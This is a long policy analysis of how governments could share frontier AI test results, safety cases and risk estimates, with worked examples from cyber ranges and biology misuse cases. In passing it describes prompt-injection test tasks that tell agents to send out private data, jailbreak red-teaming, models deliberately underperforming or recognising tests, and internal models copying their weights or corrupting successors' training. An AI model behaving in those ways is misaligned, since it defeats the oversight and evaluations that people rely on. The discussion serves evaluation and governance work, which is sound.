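Later tests support the report of a reversal. According to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on testing by the UK institute. Developers usually publish a system card, which documents a model's safety, along with the model, so the institute probably ran those tests before the release. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presented tests of three OpenAI models, including the new GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards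 disabled. The institute therefore again had more access than a customer does.

### What the dispute says about the home state's power

Britain was as well placed as any foreign government could be to have access to the models. It is a close ally of the United States, it had tested models jointly with the American institute, and Bloomberg described the British institute as the best-funded government AI body in the world. But Britain had no right to that access. The White House asked Anthropic to interrupt it, and Anthropic appears to have agreed, so no new law or formal order was needed. A country with less money and weaker ties to Washington would have even less reason to count on access.

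The request can be defended as only a delay for Britain. A model that is very good at finding software flaws may find them in American power grids and government networks, and the United States would want to repair those before more people had the model. But the delay can last past a model's release. About six weeks passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal, and the two companies launched several models in that time. A British test that starts after the launch can still help users and defenders, but it cannot influence the decision to release.

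A duty to send documents would have only partly helped Britain. The United States could have withheld the models and still sent a description of their abilities, safeguards and likely harm. But a full account of what a model can break into may reveal weaknesses that the home state wants to repair first, giving it the same reason to delay the document as the model. For cyber abilities, an exchange agreement would need a time limit on such delays, or the recipient might get the most important results after the danger had reached it.

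### The American testing framework

The US government expanded its own access to models while it was restricting foreign testers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing before release. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days of access to the models the framework covers. According to GCSP, the order focuses on cyber security and rejects compulsory licensing. CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CSIS notes that CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

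The US government can therefore gather evidence on most of the leading American models before anyone abroad can use them. Other countries know little about how it does so. The Information reported that, as of early November 2026, the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Without the details, a foreign government cannot tell which abilities lead to closer examination, how long the tests really take, what happens when a model does badly, or whether officials may share a result with an ally.

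Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of cyber tests could help developers prepare for them and attackers learn from them. This hardly applies to the basic rules, such as which kinds of model the framework covers. The government has been more open than this before: in 2024 the US institute published its methods in enough detail to show how it graded answers.

### The United States and China

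There is no public sign that the United States and China exchange test results or risk assessments. The nearest step is a plan that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned to CNBC in May 2026, according to GCSP. Under the plan, the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The protocol would cover access to models, so a government could comply fully without telling the other what its own companies' models can do.

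Both countries have material they could exchange. The framework from the Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, and its partner Concordia requires testing a model for abilities that pose extreme risks before its release. But China, where many leading open models are developed, is outside the Network, so it doesn't take part in even the modest exchange of methods among members.

### Full assessments and the documents that laws require

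Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, is the closest thing to a full assessment that other governments can read, although it comes from a company. It argues in a series of claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. One claim is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. The report also acknowledges limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic has removed some details from the public version, and no home state has taken responsibility for the report's conclusions.

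Several laws now require developers to write down parts of such an assessment. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found that all of them require developers to have a safety framework, publish at least a version of it, assess the risks of their models and mitigate those risks. Foreign governments can read the published documents. Their access to the confidential ones depends on which body receives them and what it is allowed to do with them.

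| Law | Document | Who receives it | Can it go to another government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through its code of practice | Model report, before the model goes on the EU market | The European Commission's AI Office | Yes, under a suitable confidentiality arrangement |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | The public | Yes, anyone can read them |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | No obvious route |
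| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework | The public | Yes, anyone can read it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incident reports, within 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No obvious route |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Safety framework | The public | Yes, anyone can read it |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Incident reports | State authorities | No obvious route |

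The European model report comes closest to what a recipient state would want. The developer describes the model, reports the risk assessment and the safeguards, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, which is the central argument of a safety case. The EU receives these reports from American companies because they want to sell in Europe, so it is already in the position that the Strategic Foresight Group recommends for countries that import AI. The code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission could in principle share a report with another government, such as Japan's, if the two had agreed on confidentiality, but it would not have a report on a model that the developer never puts on the European market.

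The Californian law fills some of that gap by requiring large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries would be unusually valuable to exchange because foreign governments have hardly any other way to learn about those models. The law lets the office pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments.

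Incident reports can show whether an earlier assessment was too optimistic, but they cannot replace it, because they are written after something has gone wrong. A state that had received a safety case for a model would want to know if the model's safeguards later failed.

Of the three state laws, only the Illinois law requires independent evaluation. CSIS reports that California and New York dropped that requirement from their bills before they became law. In Illinois, annual audits of large developers begin in 2028. An auditor's findings could help a foreign government that does not trust the developer's account, if that government could see more than a short public version.

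American definitions of catastrophe may also be too narrow for a recipient. According to CSIS, current state laws and bills set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. An attack that closed a small country's only large hospital for a week could be a national emergency there and still fall below the American threshold, so these laws would not require the developer to assess that risk.

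A state agency that wanted to send its confidential files abroad would also face a constitutional limit, because US states cannot make agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress. California has signed informal, non-binding memoranda with other countries on climate policy and could try the same for AI. But a federal government that objected to British testing might well object to such a memorandum too.

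## What must accompany a test result for a foreign government to use it?

A government that receives a test score from abroad needs to know how the testers got it. Two competent teams can give the same model the same questions and report scores several points apart because they prompted it or marked its answers differently. The recipient can't tell from the scores alone which team was right, or whether both were. The Network's members found this out in their first joint exercise, even though the tests were easy and every team had full access to the model.

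### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports the results. The institutes wanted to study the testing process rather than the model, so they chose public tests on which strong models already scored highly.

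One of the tests, GSM8K, consists of word problems in primary-school maths. All three institutes showed the same model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore initially measured a score of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the United States 96.4%.

To find the cause, the institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to two settings. One was how the marking program picked the final answer out of the model's text. For example, a program that looks for a number after the word "Answer" will mark a correct solution wrong if the model ends with a full sentence. The other was the limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model could write. A model that reaches the limit halfway through its reasoning never gives an answer. After the institutes corrected for this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

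A reader would not have learned of the fault in the marking program from the published margins of error. The American margin was 0.5 points and the British one 0.6, while Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American score. Such margins normally cover chance variation, not faults of this kind.

The second test, SQuAD 2.0, consists of questions about short passages. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage, so testers can see whether the model makes one up. The score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. The United States got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3.

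This time the institutes had deliberately prompted the model in different ways to see how much the prompting mattered. The American team had the model reason step by step, gave it detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them. The other two teams used basic instructions without step-by-step reasoning, and the Singaporean team added four worked examples.

A foreign government should choose among the three scores based on what it wants to know. If it is worried about a determined attacker, the American score is the best guide, since an attacker would also work on the prompts. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get. A government that received only the British score might underestimate the model by almost ten points. The institutes partly addressed this by reporting the range of scores that different amounts of effort produced.

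The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered the other scores. Kenya, for example, would need to know this before relying on the Swahili result.

The three institutes could resolve their differences because they all had the model and were willing to exchange code and logs. A country that receives an assessment of an unreleased model has neither the model nor the logs unless the home state provides them.

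### Testing AI agents

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a second exercise, which examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. The third exercise concerned agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks. The same department's page on it, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, dates from July 2025, and the full report followed in January 2026. Nine members of the Network took part, but not the United States, where several of the leading developers are based.

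Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, with about 1,200 simulated tools such as email and file readers. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. Some asked the agent directly to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send away private data. In the rest, the request was innocent but either vague or risky in a way the user hadn't noticed, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

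An agent passed if it refused a harmful request but failed if it refused an innocent one. On the vague tasks, it also failed if it could not operate its tools. A low pass rate could therefore mean that a model was dangerous, over-cautious or incompetent, and each would matter differently to a recipient. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise on conversation. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* warns that the two exercises used different models and topics, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

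Two further models acted as graders, and people checked their work. One model disagreed with the people on about 23% of the tasks, and the other on about 28%. In most languages the AI graders were more lenient, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. If an AI grader with a 23% disagreement rate passed 60 out of 100 agents, and all its errors were lenient, only 37 should have passed. The real disagreement may have been larger, since Seah and colleagues let the human graders see the AI verdicts, which could have influenced them. A recipient therefore needs to know who or what did the grading, and how often people checked it.

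The UK led the work on cyber security. Teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two sets of hacking tasks. They began with identical settings of ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

When the testers raised the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, one model did worse and the other hardly changed. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, though AISI cautions that stronger models might make better use of the extra tokens. The testers also found faults in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed. A model could still have solved those tasks another way, but the testers' setup may have contributed to some of the failures.

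The published account calls the models A to F instead of naming them. This was reasonable for a study of methods, but it means no government outside the exercise can use the scores to judge a particular model.

### The Network's guidance

The Network (NAAIMES) drew on some of these lessons in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the guidance it finished in July 2026. The guidance builds on a draft guide to automated benchmarks that NIST had opened for public comment until March.

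Under the guidance, testers who compare models should always mark them in the same way. But they may prompt each model differently if they want to know the best it can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hide the abilities of another. They should record each change to the prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

Testers should also use one set of questions to improve their prompts and a separate set to produce the final score. As a rule of thumb, they can use 70–80% of the questions for improvement and hold back 20–30% for the final score. If a tester tried fifty prompts on the same hundred questions and reported the best result, that result would be partly due to luck.

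Repeated attempts can change a score even more. Some tests use pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The 89% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 20% figure to one who will be caught after the first failure. A recipient that read only "89%" could easily mistake it for the chance that a single attack succeeds.

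Testers should record the exact version of the model and the company that ran it for them, because one company might run a compressed version that is cheaper but less capable. They should also note whether safeguards were on, and keep full logs of both the model's work and the AI grader's. Under the guidance, they should also report signs that a model recognised the test.

The guidance applies to existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It does not cover tests of agents, safeguards or uplift, or how to interpret results, all of which a recipient state would want to know about. AISI says the Network plans to work on agents next.

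### A worked example: the Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Given the test's conditions, this does not show that the new models can break into any well-defended company, though a foreign official who read only the result might conclude that it does.

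Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building and securing it with the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network has separate zones for office work, administration and research, and the model had to gain control of the research zone. Earlier ranges contained a weakness for models to find, but the institute planted none in this one.

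The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. A country that fears the weights will be stolen, or expects criminals to get round the safeguards, has good reason to look at this result. But it would need a separate test to find out how hard the safeguards are to get round.

The network's computers also had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took more than fifteen hours, which would give a security team time to notice something odd and disconnect a machine. The result therefore doesn't show that the attack would have succeeded against a bank with security staff on duty all night. The test was closer to the conditions at a small hospital with no security staff at weekends.

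The models also started with more access than the institute had intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, quotes the institute's explanation that a badly configured router let a model forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. The model could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The result is therefore good evidence about an attacker who already has a foothold, for example from tricking an employee, but weaker evidence about one who starts from the open internet. The fault doesn't fully explain the success, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

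Zorz lists other differences from a real company. The institute had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect login details, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The simulation had no cloud services, which most companies now use, and no real employees or old, forgotten systems. An up-to-date network would probably be harder to attack, but real employees make mistakes that an attacker can exploit. The institute adds that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

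An official who knows the test conditions could conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards and with some inside access, can take over a small, carefully built Windows network that nobody is monitoring. That is still alarming, and it is specific enough for the official to ask which networks in their own country resemble the one tested.

### The minimum record

The pilot, the agent exercise and Zero Energy suggest that a home state should send nine things with any score. The table shows what they might look like for GPT-6.2 Astra, using details from Zorz and from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

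| Item | Why the recipient needs it | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer may change the model after the test | A pre-release version, tested on 10–13 November |
| Elicitation | Poor prompting can hide an ability | The goal and nothing else, with safeguards off |
| Tools | An agent may fail only because it lacks software | A computer running Kali Linux, a system for security testing, and tools the model built |
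| Budget | A low limit may stop the model too early | 73.1 million tokens and $168 in the median run |
| Number of runs | One success may be luck | 12 |
| Scoring | Graders may disagree | Recovery of the research administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password |
| Human baseline | It helps to show how hard the task is | Comparison with other models; no measure of help to a human attacker |
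| Failed runs | Some failures come from faults in the test | None |
| Uncertainty | A small number of runs leaves room for chance | A true success rate of about 78% or more |

The last figure is calculated from the number of runs. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would win all twelve runs about 5% of the time, because 0.78¹² is about 0.05. The twelve wins therefore don't prove that the model always succeeds on this range. The calculation accounts only for chance variation between runs, so it doesn't help a recipient estimate how the model would do on a different network.

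The home state should list crashed runs separately, giving the number of runs that started and explaining why any did not finish. According to Constantin, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven of the runs that finished. It is reasonable to leave out a run that stopped because the testers' equipment broke. But if a run stopped because the model damaged the network it was attacking, the run is evidence about the model, and leaving it out would make the score misleading.

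The human baseline is probably the most expensive item. If skilled people need a month for a task that a model completes in a day, the model could make attacks much more common. The model may add little for experts if they can do the task in an afternoon, though it could still help people without their skills. Comparing the model with an older one is cheaper but only shows that models are improving.

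A recipient would also need to know whether the safeguards were on and where the attack began. Both could be reported under elicitation, but Zero Energy shows that a reader could badly misunderstand the result without them, so stating them separately would be safer.

### Existing reporting standards

The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* calls for testers to disclose a test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. The minimum record above doesn't include conflicts of interest. A recipient should know whether the testers work for the developer or depend on it for access, because this could affect which tests they run and how they describe the results.

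The article also shows how easily readers can overinterpret a small difference in scores. If a model answers 83 questions out of 100 correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. A home state that allowed one model and blocked the other on this evidence would have trouble defending its decision to another state.

ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. A foreign government would need the level meant for trusted bodies. It could then see, for instance, how testers built and checked a set of biology questions, even if the questions stayed secret.

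STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, is narrower and stricter. It applies to chemical and biological tests in developers' own reports. It calls for developers to report how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model and a comparison group performed, and how the developer interpreted the results. These items cover most of the minimum record and add the link to a threat. A recipient needs that link because a high score on a biology exam is not in itself evidence that a model can help someone make a weapon.

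STREAM is voluntary, and developers' reports can leave out important evidence. OpenAI's report on o1, for example, left out the results of the government tests. But the EU's code of practice, according to the NAAIMES guidance, requires developers that sign it to show that their model evaluations measure what they should, that the results hold outside the test and that others can reproduce them. These developers therefore have a reason to keep the records that other governments would need.

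### How countries share chemical test results

Chemical regulators have solved a similar problem. A company that wanted to sell a pesticide in ten countries could once have had to repeat the same animal tests in each. In 1981 the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, agreed on the mutual acceptance of data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical by the OECD's methods and under its principles of good laboratory practice, the other members must accept the data for their own assessments. Brazil, India, South Africa and several other non-members have since joined the system.

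The OECD's test guidelines specify the method in detail. To find out whether a chemical poisons fish, a laboratory exposes groups of at least seven fish to different concentrations for 96 hours and counts the deaths. It also keeps a group in clean water, and the test is invalid if more than 10% of that group die, because something was wrong with the fish or the tank. Testers of AI agents could adopt a similar rule and discard a test if the simulated computers broke down too often.

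Good laboratory practice governs how a laboratory works. Staff must write a plan before the study, name one person responsible for it and keep the raw data. Staff not involved in the study check its quality. Government inspectors visit the laboratories and audit finished studies. The United States introduced rules of this kind in the 1970s after finding serious misconduct at testing laboratories, including false results from the large Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories.

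OECD members accept one another's test data but make their own decisions. A country that must accept the results of a foreign fish test can still ban the chemical, perhaps because it would be more concentrated in that country's small rivers. This arrangement suits a transboundary assessment better than the mutual recognition that most of the 2026 proposals aim for.

AI testing lacks most of what makes this system work. The Network's guidance is a start on common methods, but it is voluntary and excludes the tests that matter most for severe harm. No international system inspects the teams that test models, whether they work for developers or governments. Models are also less stable than chemicals, because a developer can update a model without changing its name, while a chemical of a given purity is the same in Japan as in Germany.

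AI tests also become less useful over time. A developer may train a model on published questions, by accident or on purpose, a problem that toxicity tests on fish don't have. Even a secret test may soon be too easy, and Zero Energy was too easy the first time the institute used it. Governments would therefore do better to standardise how testers run and record tests than to agree on a fixed set of tasks, which could be out of date before the negotiations ended.

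*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current tests often fail to predict how AI performs in real use. Toxicity tests have the same problem, because conditions in a river differ from those in a laboratory tank, so regulators add a safety margin. Under European guidance, they may divide the lowest harmful concentration in a basic set of short-term tests by 1,000. The margin is partly a matter of judgement, but everybody applies the same one. Two governments that read the same Zero Energy report have no agreed margin, so they could reach very different conclusions about their hospitals.

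Governments could begin with tests that have a clear outcome, such as whether a model recovered a particular password. They would agree on what record must accompany each result, and let inspectors from another country's institute examine the logs. Fraud tests like those in the third exercise would have to wait, because people and AI graders still disagree too often about what counts as a pass.

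## What must a safety case and a risk estimate disclose?

A government can learn from a test record what a model did in a test, but it also needs the safety case and the risk estimate to judge the danger to its own people. The home state should disclose enough of both for a recipient government to replace an assumption it doubts with its own and see whether the conclusion changes.

### How a safety case is built

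Safety cases come from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies once had to show only that they had followed specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that companies could follow the rules without thinking through everything that could go wrong. With a safety case, the company must argue that its system is safe, and reviewers assume it is unsafe until the argument convinces them.

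Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

- the scope, which describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds;
- the objectives, which define "safe enough";
- the arguments, which explain why the system meets the objectives;
- the evidence, such as test results, forecasts, expert judgements and company policies.

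The developer turns the objective into a top claim, for example that a model adds less than a stated amount of risk. The developer then breaks this claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and keeps dividing them until each is small enough to support with evidence.

A reviewer has to check both the evidence and whether the sub-claims together support the conclusion. Suppose a developer shows that its model fails a biology exam and concludes that the model can't help anyone make a weapon. The exam result may be sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow if an attacker can connect the model to a search engine that supplies the missing facts.

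Evidence seldom proves a claim outright. Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a reason that would overturn a claim despite the evidence for it, such as a sign that the model deliberately did badly on an evaluation. A recipient needs to see which defeaters the developer considered, how it answered them and which remain open.

Buhl and colleagues expect most early safety cases to rest on inability, the argument that a model is too weak to cause serious harm. When models become too capable for that, developers must argue that safeguards control the model, that the model reliably behaves well, or that other trusted AI systems have assessed it as safe. The type of argument matters to a recipient because it affects how safe the model remains if it is stolen. A model that is safe because it is weak stays fairly safe after a thief copies it, but theft removes the protection of filters that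 run on the developer's servers.

*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, early 2025) states that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI. The unsolved problems included how to word the top claim, how to measure confidence in an argument and how far test results generalise. A recipient should therefore expect an incomplete argument and ask the developer to mark the gaps.

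### A misuse case, step by step

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for a model that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. In the example, a hypothetical developer wants to sell access to a model with expert-level knowledge of biology. The safety case's top-level claim is that the model will add less than a stated amount to the yearly risk of a deliberate, deadly outbreak.

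The developer begins with threat scenarios. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice who works alone, has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. A narrow scenario like this is easier to test, but it excludes a trained biologist or a group with its own laboratory. The developer must therefore also claim that the model adds no serious risk by any other route, and in the example this claim rests on expert judgement. A country with an armed group on its territory would want to know which scenarios the developer excluded and why. Even a censored list helps, because readers can see that something is missing. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, for example, lists eight ways an attacker might get lasting help with a known chemical or biological weapon and blacks out one of them.

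The safety case must also disclose capability tests, which measure what the model can do without safeguards. Each result needs the record of test conditions described in the previous section, and the safety case must link the result to the threat. Anthropic reports a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. That is about 2.5 times as much, below Anthropic's threshold for concern of 2.8 times. All the participants still made critical errors. The 63% is a score for a written plan, so a recipient can't read it as the chance that somebody would succeed in making a weapon.

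The trial also used a model older than Claude Opus 4.6, the report's main subject. Anthropic reserves these expensive trials for weaker models, to decide whether lighter protection is enough, and gives its strongest models the heavier protection regardless. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but a recipient that wants to know what would happen if they failed needs a trial result for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic didn't produce one.

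To test the safeguards, the developer pays a red team to get harmful answers out of the protected model and records how long each answer takes. In the method that Clymer and colleagues describe, testers who are caught keep their accounts, but the developer adds the time an attacker would need to open a new one. The result is a curve that relates hours of effort to harmful requests answered.

A recipient needs to know who was on the red team, what they earned for success, how long they tried and whether they faced the same safeguards as customers. Anthropic, for example, pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak (a trick that gets round the safeguards on almost any harmful request) and reports an average of more than 100 active hackers a month. A recipient would also want to know whether anyone tried attacks in its own languages.

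The home state can disclose which kinds of attacker the model weights should be secure against without describing the security measures. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer claims that no outsider seems both willing and able to remove the safeguards. Anthropic makes a more limited claim. It believes that most attackers would find its most heavily protected weights difficult to steal, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers. That would do little to reassure a country that mainly fears a hostile government.

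The deployment conditions must cover every route to the model, including those outside the public product. In February, Anthropic allowed one life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its real-time filters, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. Any number of authorised users with security clearances could use a US government version without those filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August report disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while the biological filters were off.

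After release, the developer has to notice new attacks and respond in time. Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working, and give the developer one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access once the estimated risk approaches the limit. They tested this rule by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. Risk took three months to pass the limit, because a novice needs a long time to complete an attack. For an attack that takes a few days, one month would be too slow. A recipient therefore needs to know both the response time and the assumed length of an attack. It also needs to know how quickly the developer has fixed past jailbreaks. Anthropic, for example, admits that it took longer than it had hoped to fix those its testers found.

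Finally, the developer should list the events that would void the safety case. A sample case by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of better prompting and tools, plus some further training, and requires a new case after that. For the biology model, the list might include:

- a universal jailbreak that stays open longer than the promised response time;
- theft of the weights;
- an update that raises the model's scores on the biology tests;
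- a new group of users without filters;
- cheaper laboratory equipment that lets less skilled people carry out an attack.

Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on observations that could change its assessment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also calls for developers to manage risk throughout a system's life. The home state would have to tell recipients about any such observation, or they would go on relying on an argument that no longer held.

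Much of the evidence in the example by Clymer and colleagues is "expert assessment" of whether the harmful requests are realistic, whether the numbers in the model are cautious enough and whether other routes to harm matter. A recipient should get the experts' qualifications, the questions they answered and the spread of their answers. If five experts put a chance at 1% and one puts it at 30%, reporting only the average would hide that disagreement.

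### Models used only inside the company

The same steps apply to a model that the developer keeps for itself, but their content changes because the users are employees and other AI systems, and the model may have access to the company's code, its computers and the training of later models. In its February report, Anthropic considers whether a model might hide weaknesses in code, corrupt the training data of its successors or copy itself outside the company. It also separately assesses a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that refuses less often, since tests of the public version may not apply to it.

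A recipient would need to know what the model can do without human approval, how much of its activity the company monitors, and how quickly the company reviews that activity. If a model takes ten minutes to copy its weights to another server, the company can prevent this with a control that blocks the transfer, but not with monitoring that reviews the action the next day.

Risk also depends on how much the model is used. Suppose the chance of a seriously harmful action is one in a million per task. At 10,000 tasks a year, the company should expect one such action per century, but at ten million tasks a year it should expect ten every year. The home state would therefore need to disclose roughly how many tasks the model performs, though the company might consider that number a commercial secret.

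The assessment would also have to arrive earlier. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, so an assessment that reached other states just before release would have missed the start of internal use. Some models may never reach customers. The August report covers Model 2, a system that appears to be more powerful than Anthropic's Mythos models and that the company does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

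### From the safety case to a number

Clymer and colleagues turn their evidence into a risk estimate with what they call an uplift model. It compares the harm to expect with the protected AI model on sale and the harm to expect without it:

extra harm per year = *a* × *D* × ∫ [*p*₁(*t*) − *p*₀(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the average harm from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, since many will give up early. The chance of success after time *t* is *p*₁(*t*) with the protected AI model and *p*₀(*t*) without it. The integral averages *p*₁(*t*) − *p*₀(*t*) over all attackers.

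In the calculation, safeguards count as a delay. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and could get them from an unprotected model in ten days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 40 days as after ten days without safeguards, but fewer people will persist that long.

A cruder calculation, with invented numbers, shows which inputs matter. Suppose 50 people a year try to start a deadly outbreak, and each has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards. If they get past, the model raises their chance of success by 0.3 percentage points, for example from 0.2% to 0.5%. The expected number of extra successful attacks a year is 50 × 0.05 × 0.003 = 0.0075.

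| Who makes the estimate | Attempts a year | Chance that safeguards fail | Uplift if they fail | Extra successful attacks a year | One extra attack every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home state | 50 | 5% | 0.3 points | 0.0075 | 133 years |
| Recipient that doubts the safeguards | 50 | 50% | 0.3 points | 0.075 | 13 years |
| Recipient that also expects more uplift | 50 | 50% | 1 point | 0.25 | 4 years |

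The recipient in the bottom row expects about 33 times as many extra attacks as the home state does, although both accept the same method and number of attempts. If the home state had sent only the figure 0.0075, the recipient could not have identified where they disagreed. The home state must therefore disclose the number of attempts, the chance of safeguard failure and the uplift separately, with a range and the evidence for each. It must also define what counts as a successful attack. A recipient may have better information than the home state on some inputs, such as police files on people who have tried to make weapons.

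The multiplication assumes that safeguard failure and uplift are independent, meaning that people who get past the safeguards gain no more from the model than other attackers would. They might gain more, because people persistent enough to defeat the safeguards may also be better at using the model's answers. If the model raised their chance of success by 2 percentage points, the home state's own figure would rise to 50 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.05, nearly seven times as high.

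Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent. But a published jailbreak can let every attacker through at once. Suppose the safeguards fail completely for one year in twenty and hold perfectly in the other nineteen. The long-run average is still 0.0075 extra attacks a year, but the expected number in the bad year is 50 × 0.003 = 0.15. A health ministry deciding how much vaccine to store needs to know about the bad year as well as the average.

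The calculation also assumes that partial help, such as a few useful answers an attacker gets before the filters react, adds no risk. It keeps the number of attempts at 50, although a capable model might encourage more people to try. If attempts doubled, every result in the table would double.

### Confidence in the whole argument

A recipient also needs to know how confident the developer is in the argument as a whole. The biology case depends on at least five steps:

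- the developer has found the threat scenarios that matter;
- the capability tests have revealed what the model can do;
- the safeguard tests are at least as demanding as real attacks;
- the weights stay secure;
- the developer responds to new attacks in time.

If an argument has five independent steps and each is 95% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A developer could honestly describe every step as very likely even though the argument has nearly a one in four chance of failing somewhere. For the whole argument to be 95% likely to hold, each step would have to be about 99% likely.

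The steps are unlikely to be fully independent. If the same overconfident team wrote all the tests, the steps could all be wrong together. The chance that all five hold ranges from 75%, if no two ever fail at once, to 95%, if they always fail together, so the 77% figure is close to the worst case. The home state should say which steps rely on the same people, data or software, so that a recipient that finds a fault in one knows which others to recheck.

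If a step fails, the developer hasn't justified its top claim, but an attack won't necessarily succeed. The 77% is therefore a measure of confidence in the argument, while the 0.0075 is an estimate of harm. The recipient needs both figures from the home state, because a low estimate of harm isn't reassuring if the developer has little confidence in the argument behind it.

### Who decides what is safe enough

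Other industries often set two limits on risk. Regulators forbid risks above the upper limit, require companies to reduce risks between the two as far as is reasonably practicable, and accept risks below the lower one. A limit can also be a comparison, so the maker of a self-driving car might have to show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. Buhl and colleagues say that regulators usually set such objectives in a regulated industry, but developers can also choose their own.

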